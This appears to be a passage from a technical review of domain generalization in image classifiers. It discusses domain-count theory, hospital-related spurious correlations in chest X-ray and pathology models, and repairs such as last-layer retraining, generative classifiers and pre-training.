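More recent theory relates the number of domains needed to how much they differ. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that at least one available classifier does reasonably well in every domain. They ask how many randomly drawn domains it takes to find a classifier whose error stays below a threshold τ, such as 30%, in nearly all new domains.

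The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, d, which is the size of the largest group of domains in which the available classifiers can produce every pattern of success and failure. A classifier succeeds in a domain if its error is below τ − α, where α is a safety margin, and fails if its error is above τ. Two domains form such a group if one classifier succeeds in both, one fails in both, one succeeds in the first and fails in the second, and one does the reverse. If the domains are so similar that success in one rules out failure in any other, d is at most 1, and one training domain is enough.

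Dwork and colleagues analyze a method that picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training domain. After training on n domains, the share of new domains in which this classifier fails is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Their lower bound has nearly the same form, though it applies to a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. The required number of domains therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, which is at most on the order of V log(1/α). Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.

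The guarantee does not apply to ERM. Suppose one rule has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while another has an error rate of 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second rule no matter how many domains it trains on, because that rule's average error rate is lower, at 25%.

Focusing on the worst domain does not always help either. In the original Colored MNIST, the color rule beats the shape rule even in the worse of the two training domains. With four random domains, an ideal version of the method would choose color only if all four p values were below 0.25 or all were above 0.75. The chance of this is 0.8%, compared with an 8.3% chance that pooling would choose color. Wang and colleagues tested a practical method that gives more weight to domains with high loss. With four domains it scored 67.1%, almost the same as ERM, which is further evidence that color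 was not the only reason for the low accuracy.

No fixed number of training examples is enough for every possible shift. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that must identify the correct rule exactly, given infinitely many possible inputs and two labels. Because there are only two labels, at least two of any three rules agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training set contains only those inputs, the learner can't tell the two rules apart, no matter how many examples it gets.

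If a rule based on shape and a rule based on texture gave the same answer for every photograph, more photographs would not help a learner choose between them, but one labeled drawing on which the rules disagree would. As with any perfect correlation, fitting biased data and lacking data would then be two descriptions of the same gap in the data. In real photographs the correlation is imperfect, and a classifier can be useful without identifying the rule exactly.

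The number of images in each domain matters as well. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

N ≥ A / E + B

where N is the average number of images per domain, E is the number of domains, and A and B depend mainly on the acceptable error and the flexibility of the classifier. With more domains, each one can be smaller, but never smaller than B. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error, so a dataset that falls short of it has no guarantee from that bound but may still be adequate. Zheng also cites work with Teng which found that a few domains can be enough if they differ sufficiently from one another.

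Zheng's bound on the error in new domains has a separate term for how much those domains differ from the training domains. Adding more images from the same training domains does not reduce this term. In *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), Zheng obtains a similar term for regularized training, which penalizes complex classifiers. Increasing the penalty does not remove that term.

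### More images, more domains or more varied pairings

Colored MNIST also shows why it matters what kind of data an engineer adds. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every row of this table:

| Addition to the two original training domains | Color agrees with the label in the pooled data | Most accurate rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | Color |
| Ten times as many images from both domains | 85% | Color |
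| 100 domains of the same size, with agreement spread evenly from 80% to 90% | 85% | Color |
| One domain of the same size, with 10% agreement | 60% | Shape |

When a classifier relies on color, adding a hundred new domains doesn't help if they pair color and label in much the same way as the old ones. Adding one domain with a different pairing is enough to make shape a better predictor than color. But more varied pairings can't make up for a missing kind of image, since even photographs of every animal against every background would not include a drawing.

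In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the training domains and the classes shown in each, while keeping the training sets similar in size. They tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed group of classes. A model trained almost entirely on photographs got 19.5% right. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, so training on other styles can partly make up for a missing one. The added styles did not help with Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles.

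When the researchers also added sketches, accuracy depended on which classes the sketches showed. With sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with those classes. When they replaced these sketches with ones of classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The replacements came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the improvement. A model trained on sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%.

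## When images from the test domain make a classifier worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding chest X-rays from the test hospital to the training set often made a classifier less accurate for some group of patients. If a classifier fails at a hospital only because it never saw images from there, adding such images should help, or at worst change nothing.

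### Training on one hospital or two

Compton and colleagues treated each of four public collections as a hospital: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). The collections list different diagnoses, so the researchers reduced the diagnoses to a shared list using code from *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021). This gave nine yes-or-no tasks: seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding".

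For each task, the researchers trained one network on a single hospital and another of the same design on that hospital plus a second one. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. The four hospitals form 12 ordered pairs, which gave 108 settings across all tasks, and they repeated the training three times in each setting. They scored each network by worst-group accuracy, its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

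Adding the second hospital lowered the score in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers shrank the two-hospital training set to the size of the original one, the score fell in 51% of the settings.

These percentages are less striking than they look because they include every decrease, however small. If the added images had no effect, chance alone would produce a decrease in about half of the settings. Matching the sizes also removes images from the first hospital. For example, shrinking PadChest plus MIMIC to 100,000 images leaves only about 29,000 from PadChest.

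The pattern of the decreases is better evidence. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital compared with the first, the worse the change in the score. Fewer than 30% of the images from NIH and PadChest show any of the seven diseases, and the score fell in 59% of settings when NIH was added and 44% when PadChest was. More than half of the images from MIMIC and CheXpert show at least one of the diseases, and the score fell in 33% of settings with MIMIC and 37% with CheXpert.

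### A correlation that neither hospital has alone

Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.0% of the CheXpert images and 1.2% of the PadChest images. Within either collection, the hospital is the same for every patient, so it can't help predict edema. It can help when the collections are pooled, because about 98% of the pooled images with edema come from CheXpert, compared with 59% of those without.

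The hospital would be a poor guide on its own, but it changes how much other evidence a diagnosis needs. Suppose some sign in the lungs is ten times as common among patients with edema as among other patients, at both hospitals. Multiplying the odds of edema in the training set by ten gives the estimate that an ideal classifier would learn for a patient with this sign:

| Training set | Patient at CheXpert | Patient at PadChest |
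|---|---|---|
| CheXpert only | 78% | 78% |
| PadChest only | 11% | 11% |
| Both, if the classifier can't recognize the hospital | 68% | 68% |
| Both, if it can | 78% | 11% |

Suppose the classifier answers "edema" whenever its estimated probability is above 50%. When trained on CheXpert alone, it detects edema in the PadChest patients who have it and show the sign. Adding PadChest images to the training data makes it miss these patients if it can identify which hospital an image came from.

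Stronger evidence in the image can overcome the effect of the hospital. To bring the estimated probability of edema to 50%, a sign has to be about 3 times as common in patients with edema as in those without it at CheXpert, and about 80 times as common at PadChest. This fits a difference that Compton and colleagues found between diseases. Adding training images from a second hospital almost always improved the score for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but seldom did so for pneumonia, although the rates of both diseases vary widely between hospitals. Pneumonia was harder for the networks to recognize, and Compton and colleagues suggest that identifying the hospital may therefore have improved their predictions more.

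### Evidence that the networks used the hospital

The networks' internal features encoded which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues took these features from each network trained to detect a disease and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict the hospital from them. The classifier was almost always right, even for hospitals that were not in the network's training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. A network trained specifically to identify the hospital was right 73% of the time when given only an 8 × 8 pixel square from the center of the X-ray, compared with 25% for guessing.

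A network can have information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis, so the researchers also compared two sets of patients. The rule "edema at CheXpert, no edema at PadChest" is right about patients with edema at CheXpert and patients without it at PadChest, and wrong about everyone else. If a network starts to use the hospital, its accuracy should rise for the patients a rule like this gets right and fall for the others. Both happened in 37 of the 47 settings where the score had fallen.

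The drop in accuracy for patients whom the rule gets wrong was almost guaranteed. In 44 of the 47 settings, the group with the lowest accuracy after pooling was one that the rule gets wrong. Since the lowest accuracy had fallen, that group's accuracy must have fallen. The simultaneous rise for patients whom the rule gets right is more informative.

Another explanation is that adding a hospital with little disease makes a network less likely to diagnose disease in any patient. In the table, the estimate falls from 78% to 68% even if the classifier can't tell which hospital an image came from. If the sign were weaker, only four times as common among edema patients as among others, the estimate would fall from 58% to 46%, and the classifier would begin to miss edema patients at both hospitals.

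But a classifier that predicts disease less often also gives fewer false alarms at both hospitals. Most of the patients whom the hospital rule gets wrong are healthy people at CheXpert, and the classifier's accuracy for them would rise. Predicting disease less often therefore should not produce the pattern found in the 37 settings if every patient counts equally. It could do so if sick and healthy patients count equally as groups and accuracy drops steeply for the few sick PadChest patients. The test makes it likely that the classifier uses the hospital, but does not fully rule out that it just predicts disease less often.

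### Why more data often helped and balancing sometimes did not

The score rose in the other 61 settings, partly because the added data included more sick patients. NIH has only about 2,800 images of enlarged hearts, and adding MIMIC brings the total to about 44,000. The classifier also trains on images from the second hospital, which should help if under-coverage is a problem. These gains can outweigh the harm from the new correlation, so a classifier may score higher even if it relies on which hospital an image came from.

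Compton and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In the edema example, this balancing would raise both estimates in the last row of the table to 78%. Adding a hospital had lowered the score in 47 settings. Balancing raised the score in 45 of them, and in 33 the balanced pair also beat the single hospital. After balancing, two hospitals were still worse than one in about a fifth of all 108 settings.

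The simplest drawback of balancing is that it discards data. Matching CheXpert's edema rate would shrink PadChest from 100,000 images to about 4,700. Balancing worsened the score in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital's data had improved it. Across all settings, balancing worsened the score in about a quarter, but in only 16% when the researchers held the size of the training set fixed.

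Compton and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which applies when an image does not fully reveal its hospital. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals are sick, and the disease always causes a shadow on the X-ray. The second hospital's scanner puts the same shadow on every image, and nothing else distinguishes the hospitals. Two thirds of the patients with a shadow are then sick, so the best classifier calls all of them sick. It is wrong about every healthy patient at the second hospital, even though the disease is equally common at both hospitals.

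They connect this argument to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for this label, and the networks' features identified the hospital 93% of the time instead of 99%. This difference is weak evidence for the explanation, because the features still identify the hospital in most images.

The success of balancing doesn't prove that the hospital correlation caused the decreases, either. Discarding healthy patients also raises the overall disease rate, from 17.5% to 26.0% in the edema example. This makes a network more likely to predict disease, so it correctly identifies more sick patients whether or not it had been using the hospital to make predictions.

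### Is it an error to use the hospital?

In the edema example, 11% is the correct probability for a PadChest patient with the sign. Doctors also take into account how common a disease is among their patients. Compton and colleagues tested on new patients from the same two hospitals, so the hospital predicted disease about as well in the test as in training, and using the hospital as a clue should help on average.

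An older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), found the same kind of average benefit using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Training on two sources gave higher average accuracy on a test set containing both than training on either one. But the pneumonia classifier did worse at hospitals that had supplied no training images, and a network could identify an X-ray's hospital with high accuracy.

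The two studies are compatible, because average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. Using the hospital to predict disease becomes bias-fitting in the full sense once the disease rates change. If an outbreak or a new heart clinic made edema as common in PadChest as in CheXpert, the correct estimate for a patient with the sign would be 78%, and a classifier that still estimated 11% would miss many patients with edema.

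Worst-group accuracy also depends on the cutoff for a diagnosis. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, so a typical network misclassified about 84% of its worst group. A hospital would probably not use such a classifier without changing its cutoff, and a different cutoff could change which training set looks better.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, show how much a cutoff can matter. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in one collection of retinal photographs and tested them on others. With cutoffs from the original collection, the networks correctly classified, on average, 72.6% of the patients with glaucoma and 50.6% of those without. The researchers then kept the same networks but chose new cutoffs using 10% of the new images. The averages became 60.9% and 67.0%, so the lower of the two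 rose by about 10 points.

Rahman and colleagues also tested pooling using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Networks trained on two collections had an average AUC of 0.695 on a third, practically the same as the 0.702 for networks trained on one. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain this lack of improvement. However, the third collection was not in the training pool, and each collection had only 485 to 705 images, so the experiment doesn't directly check the X-ray results.

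### When hospitals label differently

Compton and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals may also assign labels differently. If a faint trace of fluid was labeled as edema in CheXpert but not in PadChest, a classifier could match both sets of labels only by recognizing which hospital an image came from. Edema would also look more common in CheXpert, so part of the apparent difference in disease rates could come from different definitions. Balancing the rates would leave the contradictory labels in place.

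Datasets that share a list of diagnoses can still define them differently. "No finding" applies to 54% of the NIH images but 9% of those from CheXpert, which could reflect healthier patients, stricter labeling or both. About 41% of the PadChest images have neither this label nor any of the seven diseases, compared with about 15% in MIMIC. The mix of other conditions in the "healthy" class for pneumonia therefore differs between hospitals, which is also a coverage problem. The same radiologists would have to label images from several hospitals to show how much of the effect comes from definitions.

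Sometimes the labels may be the main problem. On a fourth glaucoma collection, G1020, the networks of Rahman and colleagues had an AUC between 0.492 and 0.502, which is close to chance. Networks trained on G1020 itself were also close to chance on its own test images. Poor results on such a collection are therefore not evidence for either bias-fitting or a missing domain.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

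A medical foundation model is a large network pre-trained on a huge collection of medical images. Researchers use its features to train small classifiers for particular diseases. These models are trained on far more varied images than the networks in the X-ray study, but their features still reveal where an image came from.

In radiology, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on chest X-ray features identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, and which of 37 institutions the image came from with 46.6% accuracy. In pathology, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and its partners tested 20 foundation models in 2026 and could identify the hospital a tissue image came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one of their examples, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because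 it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

Stain color accounts for only part of the signature. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used features from a model called UNI to identify which of 13 hospitals each breast tissue image came from. Accuracy was 67.5% with the original colors and 50.0% after the researchers standardized the stain.

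Features can reveal the hospital without causing errors. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared the influence of hospital and tissue type on a model's features. For each patch of tissue, they calculated

margin = (d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

Here d_T is the average distance, in the model's features, to the five nearest patches of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest patches of a different type from the same hospital. A tumor patch with d_T = 0.3 and d_H = 0.2 has a margin of −0.2, because its features are closer to those of normal tissue from its own hospital than to those of tumors from other hospitals.

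On lymph node patches from two hospitals, the median margins of 20 models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Hibou-L had the lowest median, and its margin was zero or negative for 99.3% of the patches. Yet a simple classifier that labeled each patch by its nearest neighbors in Hibou-L's features distinguished tumor from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy. Each hospital supplied as many tumor patches as normal ones, so every patch had many neighbors from its own hospital with the same diagnosis. A strong hospital signature can cause errors when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis.

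In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) traced the errors of classifiers built on ten pathology foundation models to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

### New hospitals and reversed pairings

Lin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an unfamiliar hospital from that of a misleading one. In one test, the training and test slides came from different hospitals. In the other, each training hospital supplied only one type of cancer, and in the test it supplied the other type. Each test had its own baseline, which used the same slides but divided them without the shift. These are the accuracies with UNI's features:

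| Task | Baseline | New hospitals | Baseline | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 94.8% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Kidney cancer type | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Sarcoma type | 95.9% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 22.4% |

The 22.4% accuracy for sarcoma is hard to explain by under-coverage alone. The task has two possible answers, so a classifier that had failed to learn about the test images should be right about half the time. To score so far below half, it must have used something that pointed to the wrong answer, and the hospital pointed to the wrong answer for every test slide.

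But the reversed test is an extreme case. Each training hospital has only one cancer type, so the hospital predicts the type perfectly, and the training data don't cover both types at any hospital. Lin and colleagues consider new hospitals the most likely situation in practice, but think one-type hospitals could occur with rare diseases. The result also depends on the foundation model. With features from CONCH, which learned from images paired with text, accuracy on the reversed lung cancer test was 90.2%, only about 3 points below its baseline.

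Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from two hospitals, gradually increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from zero to perfect. Every training set had 400 slides and the same overall proportions of each hospital and each diagnosis. The test set contained equal numbers of cancerous and benign biopsies from each hospital.

The loss is the share of a classifier's above-chance accuracy without the correlation that it lost when the correlation was added. For example, a drop from 95% to 79.2% in a two-way task is a loss of 35%, because only 45 of the original 95 points were above chance. Averaged over all strengths of correlation, the loss ranged from 6.5% to 24.5% across four foundation models. The number of slides from each hospital never changed, so a missing hospital can't explain these losses. However, coverage of the rarer combinations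 of hospital and diagnosis shrank as the correlation approached its maximum, until those combinations disappeared.

On biopsies from a third source, the same classifiers ranged from a gain of 4.8% to a loss of 12.6%. A misleading link between the two training hospitals and the diagnosis may matter less at a new hospital, because its images may resemble neither of theirs. Accuracy can still fall there for other reasons, and this measure leaves out any loss that was already present without the link.

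## What reweighting and pre-training each repair

A repair can also test why a classifier failed. If changing only the weight of each training image improves the classifier, the original images already contained the information it needed, and it had probably fit a bias. If pre-training on millions of varied images doesn't help, the cause is unlikely to be a general lack of image data. Both inferences are uncertain because most repairs change more than one thing.

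### Throwing images away

The simplest way to balance groups is to discard images until every group is the same size. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so a balanced subset keeps 224 of the 4,795. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects results in which training on such a subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ERM on the full set. Balancing also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 85.6% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and only about 1% of the images show blond men.

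This is good evidence of bias-fitting. But the networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and an untrained network would hardly learn to recognize birds from 224 photographs. The researchers also chose the training settings using validation images that included many examples from the rare groups.

Other methods keep all the images and give the rare ones more weight. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight to groups whose loss is currently high. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image.

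### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of features, z₁ to z_d, that the earlier layers computed from the image. It multiplies them by weights and adds them up:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that networks trained on biased data learn the core features well and merely give the spurious ones too much weight here. Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only these weights:

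1. Train a network by ERM on the full, biased training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take labeled images that the network did not train on, with equal numbers from every group.
4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

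Suppose a waterbird on land has a value of 1 for a bird feature and −1 for a background feature, and a positive score means "waterbird". With weights of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, the score is −1, which is wrong. If retraining changes only the weights, to 2 and 0.3, the score becomes 1.7.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, similar to the results with Group DRO. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell by about 4 points on both because the new classifier relied less on a cue that is usually right.

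Kirichenko and colleagues also checked what the networks had learned by testing them on birds against plain gray backgrounds. One network had trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% on the gray ones, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on birds against gray. The biased training set had therefore barely harmed the first network's ability to recognize birds, even though it contained no birds in unusual settings.

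ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so pre-training could have supplied those features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which agreed with the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. The bottom half always determined the class but was harder to read. It showed one of two other digits, one of two kinds of clothing, or a car or truck.

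When the two halves agreed in 100% of the training pictures, the networks relied on the top half and got every picture wrong in at least one group where the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still recover the class with high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothing. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, a new last layer worked at 95% and 99% agreement but not at 100%. A simple enough spurious feature that always matches the class in training can therefore keep a network from learning the core feature well, which leaves little for a new last layer to reweight.

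### What the balanced images add

Logistic regression on frozen features can't create new ones, so its success is strong evidence that the network had already learned useful core features. It is weaker evidence that the training data was sufficient, because the balanced images used to fit the regression were new to the network and included additional waterbirds on land.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works less well with reused training images than with held-out ones. This is probably because the network has already memorized the rare training images, so retraining on them does little to shift the last layer toward the core features. Held-out images avoid this problem, but they add examples of rare combinations as well as balancing the data. A useful control would be to retrain the last layer on the same number of new images in the original, biased proportions.

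An experiment with ImageNet backgrounds came close to this control. Kirichenko and colleagues trained separate last layers on the same frozen network, one with 45,000 ordinary pictures in nine classes and others with pictures that had random backgrounds. Training with random backgrounds made the classifier considerably better at recognizing objects in unusual places, but only slightly better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Removing a background bias does little when the shift is mainly a new visual style.

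Reliance on texture was harder to correct. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures, the share of shape-based choices in the cue-conflict test rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. It was 81% when the whole network was trained on those pictures. The original network's features may have contained too little information about shape, or contained it in a form that a single layer could not use.

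Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can compute a core feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. So the network may have learned the core feature in an earlier layer even when last-layer retraining fails.

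### A check with eight images per group

The method also needs enough balanced images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on small datasets. They trained networks from scratch, usually on 800 images with only eight in each rare group, and then retrained the last layer on 32 of the same images, eight per group. Their main score was the average of the accuracies in the four groups. These are the results for the versions in which 98% of each class had its usual misleading feature, and for a naturally biased set of ovarian follicles:

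| Task | Misleading feature | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Edited images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tumor or normal tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

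Last-layer retraining added about 4 points on average across the nine datasets in the study. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. The follicle set had 93 images per group, and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right, so retraining had errors to correct.

Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened last-layer retraining. Their study shows that balance alone may not be enough when a group has eight images. It is not a failed replication of the original result, because that result relied on new images and mostly on pre-trained networks.

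The last column shows results for a method based on counterfactual editing. An image generator makes small changes to a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A judge then decides whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed and the person is still smiling, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. If the classifier relies on watermarks, the generator will mostly produce smiling people with the "wrong" watermark, which is the combination the training set lacks.

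This method had the highest score on six of the nine datasets and raised the average by about 19 points. But its success doesn't show what caused the failures, because the edited pictures both weaken the correlation and add images of rare combinations. The judge, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, also brought in outside information. On another version of the tumor task, the method left the score unchanged at 75.4%.

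Several of these repairs also require knowing the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to find them with a tool that clusters images by which regions influenced the classifier. It worked well for background brightness. But in the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there, and it found no usable groups for gender.

### Classifiers that model how each class looks

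A generative classifier needs no group labels. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative one learns how images of each class look, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Li and colleagues built their classifiers from diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. To classify a bird, they add random noise to the picture and have the network predict that noise twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". After 100 rounds with different noise, they choose the label with the smaller average error. Learning only the background would not be enough to predict the noise well, because the network also has to predict the noise over the bird.

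They trained all the classifiers from scratch on the same images. FMoW, in the last row, is a set of satellite images with a test set from later years:

| Test | Ordinary classifier (ERM) | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |

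The generative classifier also had no images from the new hospital, so the ordinary classifier could have avoided some of its errors there without such images. But avoiding spurious features does not explain all of the improvements. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary test images, and they fell on the same trend line as the other classifiers. On CelebA they were above the trend line, but an ordinary classifier trained by sampling blond and non-blond people equally often reached 68.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the generative classifier.

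The diffusion models also worked on images compressed by a network that had been pre-trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple method fitted to each training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy at the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The compression network may therefore account for a good part of the gain on Waterbirds, although Li and colleagues conclude that it has no consistent effect overall.

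A simulation helps explain when the approach works. Each example had a core feature near +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a spurious feature that agreed with the class 90% of the time. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), a simple generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression gave that feature considerable weight until there were thousands of examples. When the core feature's standard deviation was 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

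Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers favor the features that appear most consistently with a class, which helps if those are the core features. In Colored MNIST, color matches the label more consistently than shape does, so a generative classifier would probably use color as well. These classifiers are also too slow to be practical for now because they have to predict noise repeatedly.

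### What the starting weights can change

Pre-training adds visual experience without correcting the task's own data, which makes it a natural counterpart to reweighting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues began with a theorem about logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and training chooses weights w to minimize

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x))

They make two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, which means that some kinds of variation never occur in training. The loss also has a minimum that some set of weights reaches. If gradient descent starts from w_init with a suitable step size, it then ends at

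ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

Here w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number. Every training step therefore lies in W and leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to W unchanged. Within W the loss curves upward in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches that point from any start.

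In the pet example, let the three features be shape (positive for cats), setting (+1 indoors, −1 outdoors) and darkness, which is 0 in every daytime photograph. Suppose the training data lead to a weight of 2 for shape and 1 for setting, and a positive score means "cat". The weight for darkness keeps its starting value, because no training image can change it:

| Test photograph | Shape, setting, darkness | Score if the darkness weight starts at −3 | Score if it starts at 0 |
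|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat outdoors at night | 1, −1, 1 | −2 (dog) | 1 (cat) |
| Half-hidden cat outdoors by day | 0.3, −1, 0 | −0.4 (dog) | −0.4 (dog) |

Pre-training on a set of pictures that includes dark ones might bring the darkness weight close to 0, which would repair the first error. It can't repair the second error, which comes from the link between cats and indoor settings in the training data.

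The theorem is more useful for intuition than as a description of deep networks. Taken literally, it implies that pre-training can't change predictions on images like those in the training set, yet pre-training often improves ordinary accuracy. The theorem also excludes training sets that a linear rule separates perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Finally, a subspace is broader than a distribution's support. Bulldogs on dirt could be absent from training but still be a mixture of features seen in training, and then the starting weights would make no difference.

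### Four artificial shifts

To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | One half of the classes is much rarer than the other | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
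| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They trained a vision transformer from scratch on each training set to establish a trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. They then fine-tuned pre-trained transformers, continuing their training on the same sets, and measured their effective robustness relative to this trend. Pre-training gave substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts but almost none on the in-support ones.

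The two tint experiments make the most convincing comparison because their test images were made the same way. Pre-training helped with random tints when the network had not been trained on tinted images, but not when it had been trained on many of them and had learned to associate some tints with classes.

The result held for most strengths of the correlation, but pre-training did provide some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with a random tint were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support. Very light fine-tuning also preserved some robustness to the spurious tint, because the network stayed close to its pre-trained state, but overall accuracy was lower.

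### Splitting natural test sets

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated the two by training a network to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set. For each test picture x, they used its answer to estimate how much more likely the picture is under the ImageNet distribution than under the shifted one:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] · [P(shifted) / P(ImageNet)]

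The last factor corrects for the different numbers of pictures from the two sources. Pictures with a ratio of at least 0.2 counted as in-support. For a set of 50,889 sketches, the network had to give a picture roughly a 30% chance of coming from ImageNet to reach that ratio. Only 162 sketches met the 0.2 threshold, compared with 588 of the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R and 1,920 of the 10,000 in ImageNetV2.

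The researchers compared 55 pre-trained models with a trend from 78 models trained from scratch. On the sketches and on ImageNet-R, pre-training raised effective robustness much more for out-of-support pictures than for in-support ones. The out-of-support pictures were also harder, which left more room for improvement. After the researchers reweighted the out-of-support pictures to match the difficulty of the in-support ones, the gap shrank but remained large.

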